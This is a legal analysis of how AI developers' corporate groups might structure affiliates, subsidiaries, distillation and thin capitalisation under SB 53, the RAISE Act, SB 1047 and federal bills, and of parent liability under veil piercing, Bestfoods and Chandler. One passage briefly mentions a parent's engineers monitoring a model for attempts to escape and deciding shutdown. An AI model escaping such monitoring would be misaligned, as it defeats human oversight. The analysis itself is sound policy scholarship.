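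If Saleco is a third party, Devco deploys the model by handing it over for sale, and the report is due at once. If Saleco is not a third party, the handover is not a deployment. Saleco then supplies the model to the public, but it is not a frontier developer because it trained nothing, so Devco would argue that nobody owes the report.

The act does not define "third party". Saleco might count as one because it is a separate legal person. Governor Hochul's memorandum on signing New York's original act, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also seems to use the phrase in a way that includes affiliates. It mentions a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party", and "unaffiliated" would be unnecessary if affiliates could never be third parties. But the memorandum is weak evidence of what California's legislature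 meant, and many commercial contracts use "third party" for someone outside the whole group.

A stronger reply is that Devco makes its model available to Saleco's customers through Saleco, much as a carmaker supplies drivers through dealers. Those customers are third parties on any reading, whether or not Saleco is one, and the definition does not require direct supply. On this view, Devco must publish the report by the time Saleco opens the service to the public.

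The group might also claim that Saleco received the model to develop it. This would be plausible if Saleco spent months on further training before deciding whether to sell anything, but much less plausible if it only added a logo and a payment page.

Denying that Saleco is a third party also has a drawback. If affiliates are not third parties, their use of the model starts to look like internal use. The risk summaries that a large developer sends California would then cover a model used throughout Holdco's businesses.

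Even if the argument succeeded, it would remove only the duty to publish a transparency report. Devco would still need a safety framework and would still have to report critical incidents, because those duties follow from having trained the model. New York also requires a large developer to renew its ownership statement whenever a frontier model changes owners, so the regulator would learn of an outright transfer from Devco to Saleco.

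### Funding a laboratory without controlling it

Suppose Holdco sells its 73% of Devco to Devco's founders. Cloudco keeps its 27%, has $100 billion in annual revenue and provides most of the money for training. Devco has earned $60 million in the past three years and spent $3 billion on AI. If Cloudco does not control Devco, Devco is an ordinary frontier developer in California, without a large developer's duties. *More on SB 53* warned more generally that revenue thresholds can favor large buyers that outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. A company can also use a license-and-hire deal to obtain a laboratory's technology and staff without owning shares.

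In California, Cloudco's contracts would matter as well as the 27%. They might let Cloudco veto training runs, choose release dates or cut off the only computers Devco can use. If a court adopted the practical test of control, those rights could make the two companies affiliates, and Devco would then count as large.

Only large frontier developers have to file New York's ownership statement, which must list everyone with a stake of at least 5% if the developer is privately held. If Devco is large only because Cloudco controls it, the regulator needs to know about Cloudco before it can demand the statement that names Cloudco. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, and might use that power to define control. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power.

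Control of Devco matters less under the FRONTIER Act. Devco meets the lower tier's revenue and spending tests on its own, because the money it spends counts as its own spending even if Cloudco invested it. Devco would meet the top tier's $5 billion revenue test only if Cloudco counted as an affiliate.

This arrangement is also the easiest of the six to defend, provided that the investor cannot direct the laboratory. The problem arises when an investor keeps practical control but avoids being classified as a controller.

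### Dividing sales under the AI Kill Switch Act

A separate federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), measures company size by revenue from the AI system itself. It would require covered companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill applies to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

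Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026. It was still in committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Suppose Saleco runs the model and sells $900 million of access a year. If Holdco divides the business among three subsidiaries with $300 million each, each subsidiary's total still includes the full $900 million, because affiliates' revenue counts toward it. The bill's definition of an affiliate does not require control to run through an intermediary, so it avoids the FRONTIER Act's drafting problem.

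Devco could instead license the model to three unrelated companies that run it on their own computers, earn $300 million each from users and pay Devco a 30% royalty. The model would earn $900 million in total and Devco would receive $270 million, so none of the four companies would reach $500 million. A 60% royalty would bring Devco $540 million, but Devco could still argue that it does not operate the system.

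The bill addresses this plan directly by requiring the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, taking into account what the systems can do and how developers distribute their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior). A rule could therefore cover Devco or the three operators. The plan is also a poor bargain. At the 30% royalty, the group gives up $630 million a year in gross revenue and hands its most valuable asset to outsiders, just to avoid maintaining a shutdown capability that a prudent developer would probably want anyway.

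It would be cheaper for a group to divide functions between affiliates than to divide sales between unrelated companies. The bill adds affiliates' revenue together, but it covers a company only if that company both operates the system and offers it to third parties. Suppose Devco runs the servers and Saleco signs the contracts. Devco would argue that it supplies the system only to Saleco, and Saleco would argue that it does not operate the system.

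Neither argument is strong. Devco's servers answer the customers' requests, so Devco supplies those customers through a hosted service. Saleco probably runs an application that contains the model, and operating a system that incorporates the technology is enough to be covered. The group would have to win both arguments to avoid the shutdown order, since a single covered company could receive it.

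If affiliates are not third parties, the bill would not cover a powerful model that only Holdco's companies use. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* raises a related doubt about the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

### Distilling a smaller model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model gains some of the large one's abilities at much lower cost. Suppose Devco trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps it private. Saleco then uses the large model's outputs to train a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and sells it.

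The small model is well below the threshold, and would remain so even if a court counted the computing used to produce its training material. If the large model performs 2 × 10^12 operations for each fragment of text it writes and produces 2 trillion fragments, this adds 4 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25, less than a quarter of the threshold. The small model would be a frontier model only if the large model's own training counted as well.

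That is hard to fit into the text, because SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run together with that used for later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", whereas Saleco has trained a new model and left the large one unchanged. The result could differ if Saleco started from the large model's weights, for example by removing parts of the model and retraining the rest. Its product would then be a modified version of the large model, and the original 3 × 10^26 operations would count towards it.

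New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing costs exceeded $5 million, as JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains. The legislature removed that clause in March 2026 when it adopted California's definitions. Saleco would cite the removal as evidence that lawmakers deliberately excluded distilled models.

The other replies concern the large model. Devco is still a frontier developer, and using the large model to produce training material for a commercial product may well be extensive internal use. Devco must cover that use in its framework and its summaries to the state. But Saleco does not have to publish a transparency report on the model that people use, or report incidents involving it.

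The two federal bills go further. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally extend to models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. The Kill Switch Act counts the computing used to "develop" a system, which is broader than "train" and might include the computing used for the large model.

A group gains little from using two companies for this method. Devco could distil and sell the small model itself, and it would still be below the threshold. The gap exists because the laws measure risk by training computation, so a rule about affiliates alone would not close it.

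### Training in a thin subsidiary

In the last arrangement, the group accepts regulation. Devco trains the model, publishes every report and has only $50 million. It rents its computers from Holdco, and Saleco collects revenue from customers and passes the profits to Holdco.

Devco can easily pay the fines in California and New York, but the FRONTIER Act's daily fines could exhaust its assets in 50 days. If the model causes a $10 billion disaster and Devco alone is liable, it can pay only 0.5% of the damages.

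The state laws do little about this. The RAISE Act sets no minimum capital, requires no insurance, and gives victims no right to sue for violations. It preserves any remedies they have under other laws, so they could still sue Holdco for its own conduct or ask a court to pierce the veil. The act also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Devco might blame Saleco or Holdco, which could bring out useful evidence but would not by itself make either one pay.

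Saleco is a weak point in the plan because it deals with the public, and victims may be able to sue it for its own failure to warn customers or stop a dangerous use. If Saleco has $3 billion in the bank, Devco's lack of assets protects the group much less. Holdco would have to keep Saleco short of assets too, but creditors can sometimes recover assets that a company gave away while insolvent or to cheat them.

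### What makes these plans costly

A group that escaped one statute would often remain under another. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so training in a foreign subsidiary would not be enough on its own. From January 2027, a group that splits its training to exploit California's wording will also have to keep its model out of New York or persuade a court there that its companies did not act in concert.

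Engineering is a more serious obstacle. The people who finish a model need to know how it was trained, and often send it back for changes. If Devco and Saleco share staff, computers and managers, their emails will show a joint project under Holdco's direction. Working more independently would strengthen their legal argument, but it would also make the work harder and slower in a very competitive market.

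Tax rules add to the difficulty. Tax authorities generally require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, so Devco would not stay poor if it sold Saleco a valuable model. The usual way around this is for Saleco to own the model and pay Devco its costs plus a modest fee. But the tax authorities will then expect Saleco to make the important decisions about the project, and records of those decisions would help prove that Saleco initiated the training.

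Customers and suppliers can undo the separation by contract. A bank that builds its services on the model may insist on a guarantee from Holdco, and so may a data center owner that signs a five-year lease with Devco. These guarantees protect only the companies that negotiate them, so they do not help someone who is injured by a stranger's use of the model and has no contract with any company in the group.

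Reputation matters most where outsiders can see what is missing. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, so a leading laboratory that suddenly claimed to be exempt would attract attention. It would also invite new legislation. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and further laws may then be necessary. Few large groups would find such a reorganization worthwhile just to avoid some reports and modest fines.

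The thinly capitalized subsidiary avoids most of these drawbacks. The whole research team can work in Devco, which complies openly with every statute, and outsiders have little reason to ask how much money it holds until an accident happens.

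## SB 1047's clause on disregarding corporate formalities

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, directly addressed thinly funded subsidiaries. It would have required courts to make affiliates pay if a group had arranged its companies so that California could not collect. SB 53, its milder successor, has no such rule.

The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. California's attorney general would have enforced that duty. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), capped the penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the caps would have been $100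 million and $300 million. Devco, the hypothetical subsidiary with $50 million, could have paid half of the maximum first penalty.

### The two conditions

The clause required courts to "disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities" if two conditions were met. First, the affiliates had to have taken steps, in developing the group's structure, to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". Second, the structure resulting from those steps had to be one that would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief (a court order to do or stop doing something).

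Almost everyone who forms a limited company means to limit liability, so courts would have had to rely on the word "unreasonably", which the bill did not define, to distinguish abusive structures from ordinary ones. A group that bought a laboratory and kept it as a separate company because it already had its own contracts and employee share plan would have had a reasonable explanation. Holdco's explanation would have been much weaker if its executives had chosen the $50 million figure because it was the most they were willing to lose in a disaster.

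The condition about recovery would have protected a group whose developer could pay. If Devco had $3 billion, the state could collect the $100 million from Devco itself, whatever Holdco's motives. The clause would not have applied either if Devco was poor only because its product had failed, since the group's structure would not have caused the lack of money. But the structure might frustrate a court order even if Devco were rich, for example if the court ordered Devco to shut down a model while Saleco held the only copy and ran the servers.

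Some structures would have been harder to classify. Suppose Holdco gave Devco $2 billion at the start and took most of it back in dividends over three years. The attorney general would argue that moving the money was part of developing the structure. Holdco would reply that moving the money had not changed the structure. The state might then have had to rely on creditors' separate rights to recover the money.

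The bill also did not define "affiliated entities", so it was unclear whether Cloudco, with its 27% stake in Devco and its powerful contracts, could have counted as one. Cloudco could also have argued in its defense that it did not design the group.

### From the March text to the final bill

The bill went through ten rounds of amendment between February and September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), but every version included the clause and required both conditions. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, as Senator Wiener introduced it in February, applied the clause only if "both of the following are true". The same words appear in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyzes the March 20 version, and in the final text.

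The Senate committee's opening summary lists the two conditions without saying that both must hold. So does the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written for a June hearing. Someone who read only those summaries might think that a structure that frustrated recovery was enough on its own, which would have made the clause far harsher.

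The wording around the conditions did change, mostly in ways that made the clause narrower:

| | March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the steps | Anyone | The affiliated entities |
| Link between the steps and the failure to recover | None stated | The failure must result from the steps |
| What the structure would frustrate | Penalties or injunctive relief | Penalties, damages or injunctive relief |
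| Extent of the liability | No stated limit | "To the maximum extent allowed by law" |

The change in whose steps counted could have decided a case. Suppose Holdco also owns a supermarket chain that played no part in setting up Devco. Under the March wording, Holdco's scheme might have been enough to make the chain liable as an affiliate, whereas under the final wording the chain could have argued that it had taken no steps itself.

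The clause applied to the maximum extent allowed by law, probably because California could not remove some legal limits by statute. For example, a court can order a company to pay only if it has jurisdiction over that company, and it might not have had jurisdiction over a foreign affiliate with no connection to California.

The March version also had a separate sentence making defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, whether or not they had abused the corporate form. If Devco and Saleco had each broken the law, the state could have collected both penalties from Saleco. The April 16 amendments deleted this sentence (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). After that, the clause on corporate formalities was the only part of the bill that expressly allowed one company's penalty to be collected from another.

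A companion provision in the final text would have voided contracts that required customers to take over a developer's liability under the bill in exchange for access to its products. Read literally, the provision would also have voided a license in which Saleco promised to pay Devco's penalties in return for using the model, even though that promise would have made the penalties easier to collect. It would not have voided a guarantee from Holdco that was not tied to access.

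### California's ordinary tests

Without a special clause, a plaintiff in California who wants to hold a company's owner liable for the company's acts has to use the alter ego doctrine, the state's version of veil piercing. The plaintiff must prove that the company and its owner have such a unity of interest and ownership that they are no longer separate, and that it would be inequitable to treat the acts as the company's alone. Courts look at many facts, including whether the owner mixed its money with the company's, used the same offices and staff, ignored corporate formalities or gave the company too little capital. Normally, no single fact is decisive.

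In *Sonora Diamond v. Superior Court* (2000), a California appeals court refused to treat a parent as the alter ego of its mining subsidiary. The court explained that the alter ego doctrine does not protect every unpaid creditor, and applies where something like bad faith makes it unfair for the owner to rely on the company's separate status.

Thin capital can help to prove both parts of the test. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), the parents of a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool had won $10,000 from the company that ran it. The company had never had any substantial assets, and California's Supreme Court considered that enough to support a finding of alter ego. It sent the case back, however, because the man the parents were pursuing for the money had not had a chance to contest the original claim. California courts compare a company's capital with the business it does and the risks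 it runs. By that measure, $50 million is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

The alter ego doctrine traditionally can make an owner liable for its company's obligations, as Holdco might be for Devco's in the example. Single-enterprise liability extends the doctrine to a sister company such as Saleco. The plaintiff must show that the affiliates are so integrated that they amount to one business, and must still show that treating them as separate would be inequitable. In *Toho-Towa v. Morgan Creek Productions* (2013), an appeals court applied this rule to let a Japanese film distributor enforce a judgment against an affiliate of the film company that owed it money.

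*Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), which often comes up in discussions of single-enterprise liability, is a Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision and does not bind California courts. A drunk driver's victim had won a judgment of millions of dollars against the company that held a restaurant's liquor license, and tried to collect from a property company connected with the same family. The court accepted that one affiliate can sometimes be liable for another's debt but refused to apply the rule in that case. Under its approach, liability passes from the debtor up to a common owner who has abused the corporate form, and then down only to the sister companies that served the abuse, so common ownership and a shared business purpose are not enough.

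| Rule | What the plaintiff proves about the companies | What else the plaintiff proves |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's clause | They are affiliated | They purposely and unreasonably limited liability, and this would frustrate recovery |
| Alter ego (California) | The company and its owner are not really separate | Respecting the separation would be inequitable |
| Single enterprise (California) | The affiliates operate as one business | Respecting the separation would be inequitable |
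| *Mortimer* (Pennsylvania) | They have a common owner | The owner abused the corporate form, and the sister company served the abuse |

The clause would have been most useful against a group that observed every corporate formality. Suppose Devco has its own directors, accounts and offices, but Holdco has given it very little money. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that the two companies are not really separate. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would not have needed to prove this if internal documents showed that Holdco had underfunded Devco to limit liability.

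In a badly run group, the ordinary test could have been easier to satisfy than the bill's. If Holdco paid its own expenses from Devco's account and kept no proper records, but had never thought about liability, the attorney general could have shown a lack of separation but not a purpose of avoiding liability. The bill preserved other law, so the state could have argued both grounds in the same case.

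The clause also imposed a duty on the judge by using the word "shall", whereas alter ego is an equitable doctrine that leaves the judge considerable discretion. But the duty covered only recovery under the bill's own enforcement section. Someone injured in an AI disaster who sued Devco for negligence would have been relying on other law, and would still have had to meet one of the ordinary tests to reach Holdco's money.

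### Reactions, the veto and New York

The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the most direct explanation of the clause, describing it as a response to "potential corporate shell games". Their analysis also quotes the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, on catastrophic risk, safety testing and the dominance of a few large companies.

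Opponents objected to the bill's liability provisions more generally. In March, a coalition of business groups led by CalChamber (2024) complained of "harsh penalties" for breaking vague and impractical requirements. CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), a letter urging Newsom to reject the final bill, complained of "untenable liability risks" that would stop developers from releasing large models openly. Both objections concerned what developers might owe and would have applied equally to a developer with no affiliates.

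The bill's history also suggests that the clause was not a major point of dispute. It stayed in the bill even though Wiener gave up much else to win support, including the penalty of perjury for false certifications and a new state agency division to supervise developers. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also lists limits on civil penalties for violations that caused no harm.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he criticized it for regulating models according to their size and cost instead of how people use them, and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention affiliates, and there is no good evidence that the clause influenced his decision.

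New York's RAISE Act probably began with a similar clause, since the bill introduced in March 2025 took much of its approach to liability from SB 1047. The amended act has no such clause, but it is less clear whether the legislature removed it before passing the bill in June 2025 or in the March 2026 rewrite. The closest thing to shared liability left in the act is its rule on groups acting in concert, which depends on what companies did together, regardless of how they arranged their assets.

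### *Dewberry* and statutes that do not mention affiliates' liability

In *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025), a trademark case, the US Supreme Court considered how to read a statute that makes only "the defendant" pay. Dewberry Group provided services to property companies owned by the developer John Dewberry. It charged them less than the market price and reported losses, while the property companies made tens of millions of dollars. Dewberry kept Dewberry Group operating with at least $23 million of his own money.

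Dewberry Engineers, an unrelated business, sued Dewberry Group for using its name but did not sue Dewberry Group's affiliated property companies. Federal trademark law lets a successful plaintiff recover the "defendant's profits". Dewberry Group had none on paper, so the trial court treated it and its affiliates as a single entity and awarded almost $43 million based on the affiliates' profits.

The Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "defendant" has its ordinary legal meaning, the party the plaintiff has sued. The property companies were not defendants, and the plaintiff had not tried to pierce the corporate veil. Common ownership therefore did not allow the court to count their profits as Dewberry Group's.

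The same reasoning makes it harder to collect from a developer's affiliates under a statute that does not mention their liability. SB 53 imposes its fines on the large frontier developer. A court that followed *Dewberry* would read this as the company that meets the definition, and would expect California to establish a separate legal ground for collecting from Holdco. The act's revenue test further weakens the argument for Holdco's liability, because it shows that the legislature knew how to include affiliates when it wanted to. *Dewberry* does not bind California's courts when they interpret a California statute, but it rests on a principle of corporate separateness that they also accept.

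Trademark law lets a judge adjust an award of profits that is too small, which may offer a way around the problem. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this power allows a judge to look beyond a company's accounts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that courts need not ignore economic reality. If a company provides services to its affiliates far below the market price, some of the profit the affiliates report may really be the company's.

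Suppose Devco licenses a model to Saleco for $10 million when an outsider would pay $300 million. Under Sotomayor's approach, a judge calculating Devco's profits might add the missing $290 million. That would help if a future AI statute based its penalties on a developer's profits, but it would not put the money in Devco's bank account. SB 1047 avoided calculating profits by basing its penalties on the cost of computing, which is harder to shift to an affiliate on paper. The group could still have left Devco unable to pay, so the bill also needed the clause.

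A plaintiff can avoid part of the problem in *Dewberry* by naming the affiliates as defendants from the start. The plaintiff must still prove that each affiliate broke the law itself or that a court should disregard its separate status.

### Louisiana and Ohio

When an AI statute does not address affiliates' liability, courts have to apply a state's general company law. Many courts use the law of the state where the company was formed, so two developers formed in different states could face different rules over the same disaster in California.

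Louisiana's courts developed one of the country's broadest rules for disregarding the separation between affiliated companies. In *Green v. Champion Insurance* (1991), an appeals court treated a failed insurer and its affiliates as a single business enterprise after considering 18 factors, such as common directors, shared offices and inadequate capital. A plaintiff did not have to prove fraud. In 2024, Louisiana's legislature passed a statute on when courts may disregard that separation, so readers can no longer safely rely on the older decisions alone.

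Ohio's courts have been much stricter. Since *Dombroski v. WellPoint* (2008), plaintiffs have had to show, to pierce the veil, that the owner used its control to commit fraud, an illegal act or a similarly unlawful act. In *Minno v. Pro-Fab* (2009), Ohio's Supreme Court also refused to let plaintiffs pierce one company's veil to reach a sister company, because sister companies do not own or control each other. A bill in the state's legislature, SB 146, addresses the same subject.

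These measures belong to general company law, whereas SB 1047's clause applied only to violations of a single AI act and specified when courts must impose liability. The difference would matter most for Saleco. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have collected Devco's penalty from Saleco by proving that the two companies had helped design a structure that kept the money out of reach. If a court applied the rule in *Minno*, a veil-piercing claim against Saleco would fail even if it had received all the revenue from Devco's model.

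## United States v. Bestfoods and parent liability for pollution

A victim who cannot get a court to pierce a developer's corporate veil may still be able to sue the developer's parent for the parent's own conduct. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over who should pay to clean up a chemical plant. The Court had to decide how closely a parent can supervise a dangerous activity at its subsidiary before the activity counts as the parent's own. The same question arises when an AI company sets a subsidiary's safety policy, controls the subsidiary's computers or approves its releases.

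### The Ott plant

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, or Superfund) makes polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites. Those who must pay include anyone who "owned or operated" a facility at the time of the pollution. Liability is strict, and it is joint and several if the harm cannot reasonably be divided.

Waste from Ott Chemical's plant near Muskegon, Michigan, contaminated the site. From 1965 to 1972 Ott was a subsidiary of CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods. Ott no longer existed when the government sued for cleanup costs, so the government sought them from CPC.

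The trial court held CPC liable because CPC had chosen Ott's directors and filled Ott's senior posts with CPC officials, and because another CPC official had helped shape Ott's environmental policy. The Sixth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, reversed. It accepted that a parent could be liable if the parent ran the plant in the subsidiary's place or as a joint venture with the subsidiary, but otherwise required the government to pierce the veil. The government could not do that, because the two companies had kept separate identities and CPC had not used Ott to commit fraud.

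Other appeals courts had been much harder on parents. Hopkins (1999), in *United States v. Bestfoods*, an article named after the case, traced their approach to a New York dispute in which a court made the sole shareholder of a company that owned contaminated land pay. The company existed only to own the site, so running the company meant running the site. Later courts applied the same reasoning to parents of ordinary businesses, where running the company and running a site are different things. Courts that read the statute more strictly, such as the Fifth Circuit, replied that CERCLA did not mention parents. Hopkins thought both sides had neglected the parent's relationship with the plant.

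### Two ways to make the parent pay

The Supreme Court unanimously set aside the Sixth Circuit's decision and sent the case back. It held that a parent is liable for its subsidiary's conduct only if a court can pierce the corporate veil. Limited liability is so basic that Congress would have to change it expressly, and CERCLA does not do so. The Court relied on the same principle of corporate separateness in *Dewberry* 27 years later.

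But a parent that operated the plant itself is liable as an operator, whether or not a court could pierce the corporate veil. CERCLA defines an operator only as a person "operating" a facility, so the Court gave the word its ordinary meaning, someone who manages or directs a facility's affairs. It then narrowed this to managing or directing operations "specifically related to pollution", such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance.

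Control over a subsidiary is not enough to make its parent an operator. A parent that appoints every director of a chemical company, sets its prices and takes all its profits is not an operator if it leaves the plant to the company's own managers. A parent that takes little interest in the business but sends an engineer who decides where to bury the waste probably is an operator, even though it controls far less of the company.

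*U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) sets out the Court's three examples of a parent operating a plant, along with later decisions. In the simplest, the parent runs the plant in place of its subsidiary, or alongside it in a joint venture. A parent can also operate a plant through someone who holds office in both companies, if he departs so far from normal practice that he is really serving the parent. In the third example, an employee of the parent who has no position at the subsidiary manages or directs work at the plant.

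### Officers with two jobs

The Supreme Court presumed that people who hold positions in both a parent and its subsidiary are normally acting for the subsidiary when they make decisions about its plant. The trial court had assumed that they were acting for CPC, the parent. Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?* quotes the Court as saying it "cannot be enough" for liability that these officers made policy decisions and supervised activities at the plant.

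A plaintiff can overcome the presumption with evidence that the officer was serving the parent. The presumption is weakest when a decision plainly hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent. For example, if an officer of both companies has the subsidiary store the parent's waste without charge, it is hard to believe he did so for the subsidiary's benefit.

Courts judge these cases by how parent companies normally behave. The Supreme Court regarded monitoring performance, supervising budgets and issuing general policies as normal. It did not explain where judges should find the other norms, and Hopkins expected the uncertainty to produce inconsistent decisions. A few months later, three judges in a case about a town dump disagreed over whether a town had to control the dump day to day to count as an operator, or whether continuing to pay for repairs and equipment was enough.

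### What happened to CPC

The Supreme Court thought that CPC might still be liable because of its environmental affairs director, who had no position at Ott. At oral argument, the justices heard that he had told Ott's officials to limit their cooperation with regulators. He had also advised Ott to delay spending on pollution control and not to tell regulators about an expensive treatment option.

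When the case returned to the trial court, CPC won. According to Cannon and Michaels, the court found that Ott had not followed this advice. The director had never visited the plant and had attended only one meeting with state regulators. Other CPC employees had given Ott detailed instructions for making certain chemicals, including temperatures and pressures, but Ott's own staff ran the process, and Ott charged CPC market prices. The court compared the arrangement to a customer ordering goods from a manufacturer.

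Parents won most of the other early cases too. Courts considered it normal for a parent to inspect its subsidiary's plants, buy it environmental insurance, have its own lawyers negotiate with regulators or approve the subsidiary's capital spending. The exception was *United States v. Kayser-Roth* (2001), where an officer of the parent who held no position at the subsidiary had chosen to use the chemical that caused the pollution. He had also directed studies of the subsidiary's costs and played a central part in its decisions about environmental compliance.

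These decisions leave parents a lot of freedom, although Cannon and Michaels point out that courts mostly considered each activity separately. The courts gave little guidance on whether many small interventions could add up to operating a plant.

### A parent that supervises an AI laboratory

CERCLA covers hazardous substances, not the harm caused by an AI model's outputs. Courts have applied the operator test under the Clean Air Act, so the test could matter for pollution from an AI group's power supply, such as the gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven. The analysis below assumes a new statute that imposes the same kind of liability on anyone who operates a frontier model.

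If Holdco required all its subsidiaries to test their models for biological-weapons risks before release, that would not make it the operator of Devco's model, because the policy is general. Holdco might become the operator if its safety staff chose the tests for a particular model, interpreted the results and told Devco's engineers which safeguards to remove. CPC's defense also depended on Ott having ignored its advice. If Devco always did what Holdco's staff suggested, a court might conclude that the suggestions were really orders.

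Control of the computing cluster is harder to classify because a model, unlike a chemical plant, is not a place. If the statute treated the cluster as the facility, Holdco could be liable just for owning it. If the facility were the model, Holdco might be no more than a landlord, especially if it charged Devco a market rent and let Devco decide how to use the computers. Controlling something a business badly needs is different from managing its hazards. In *PPG Industries v. United States* (2020), which Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) discusses, a federal appeals court refused to treat the US government as the operator of a chromium plant, although the government had regulated chromium production and distribution during the Second World War.

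Holdco would face a greater risk of liability if its engineers guarded the model's weights, monitored the model for attempts to escape and decided when to shut it down. If thieves stole the weights because those engineers had ignored a warning, Holdco would have been managing the operations that failed. The same facts would be much less useful to someone harmed by the model's bad medical advice. Hopkins describes a narrow reading of *Bestfoods* under which the parent's control must relate to the particular hazard that caused the loss.

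Approving releases is the most difficult case. Parents normally approve large investments, and Holdco's board might approve a release in the same way, after a short presentation on costs and expected sales. But releasing a model also exposes the public to its risks. If a Holdco committee studied the safety tests, set conditions and overruled Devco's managers, its role would look more like that of the officer who chose the chemical in *Kayser-Roth*.

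It would also matter which positions the committee's members held at each company. If Holdco's chief executive had no position at Devco and ordered it to release a model despite its safety team's objections, he would closely match the Court's third example. If he also chaired Devco's board, a court would presume that he gave the order on Devco's behalf. Emails showing that he wanted the release to support a sale of Holdco's shares could overcome that presumption.

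### Writing an operator rule for AI

A statute that copied CERCLA would have to impose liability on any person who operates a frontier model, not just on its developer. It would not need to mention parents, because "any person" includes them. Under SB 53, by contrast, Holdco could control every release of a model that Devco had trained on its own initiative and still have no duties.

The statute would also have to say what counts as the facility. The best choice is probably the model together with the systems used to train, store and run it. If the definition covered only the computers, Holdco could move the model to a rented cluster, and if it covered only the weights, it might leave out failures in the system that controls access to them.

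"Operate" would need a definition connected to the hazard, such as directing a model's safety tests, security, release, monitoring or shutdown. Without one, a court might borrow the *Bestfoods* test and have to decide for itself what the AI equivalent of waste disposal is. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act refers to companies that operate an AI system, but uses the word only to determine who must be able to shut the system down.

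Finally, the statute would have to impose a debt on the operator. CERCLA makes an operator liable for cleanup costs, so a parent can have to pay far more than its subsidiary owns, but a fine on the scale of SB 53's would not be that large.

Until such a law exists, a victim who wants to hold Holdco directly liable will usually have to rely on negligence. He must prove that Holdco owed him a duty, acted carelessly and caused his injury. Many American states recognize a duty of care when one company takes on safety work for another, and English courts have examined how such a duty can arise inside a corporate group.

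### Three English cases

In *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld David Chandler's claim against the parent company of Cape, the asbestos group that had won the 1989 ruling on veil piercing. Chandler had loaded bricks for a Cape subsidiary for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962, near an open-sided asbestos factory, and fell ill with asbestosis about 50 years later. By then the subsidiary no longer existed, and its insurance did not cover the disease.

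Cape had employed a group medical adviser to protect workers throughout the group, and a scientist who looked for ways to reduce dust. Its board had discussed and approved many aspects of production. The subsidiary had its own doctor and safety committee, but that did not protect Cape. The court ruled that a parent can owe a duty to a subsidiary's employees if:

- the two companies' businesses are the same in a relevant respect;
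- the parent has, or should have, better knowledge of health and safety in the industry;
- the parent knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe;
- the parent knows, or should foresee, that the subsidiary or its employees will rely on that better knowledge.

The parent does not have to control everything the subsidiary does. Lady Justice Arden also denied that the court was piercing the corporate veil, in a passage quoted by Corporate Law and Governance's *parent company owed duty of care to subsidiary company employee* (2012). Cape was liable because it failed to use its own knowledge properly, not because it owned the subsidiary.

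An AI group could easily meet this description. Suppose Holdco has a team of biologists who assess dangerous models, and Devco has no comparable experts. Devco waits for the team's assessment before each release, and the biologists miss an obvious danger because they are rushing. Devco's staff could rely on *Chandler*, but the victims of an AI disaster will more often be people outside the company.

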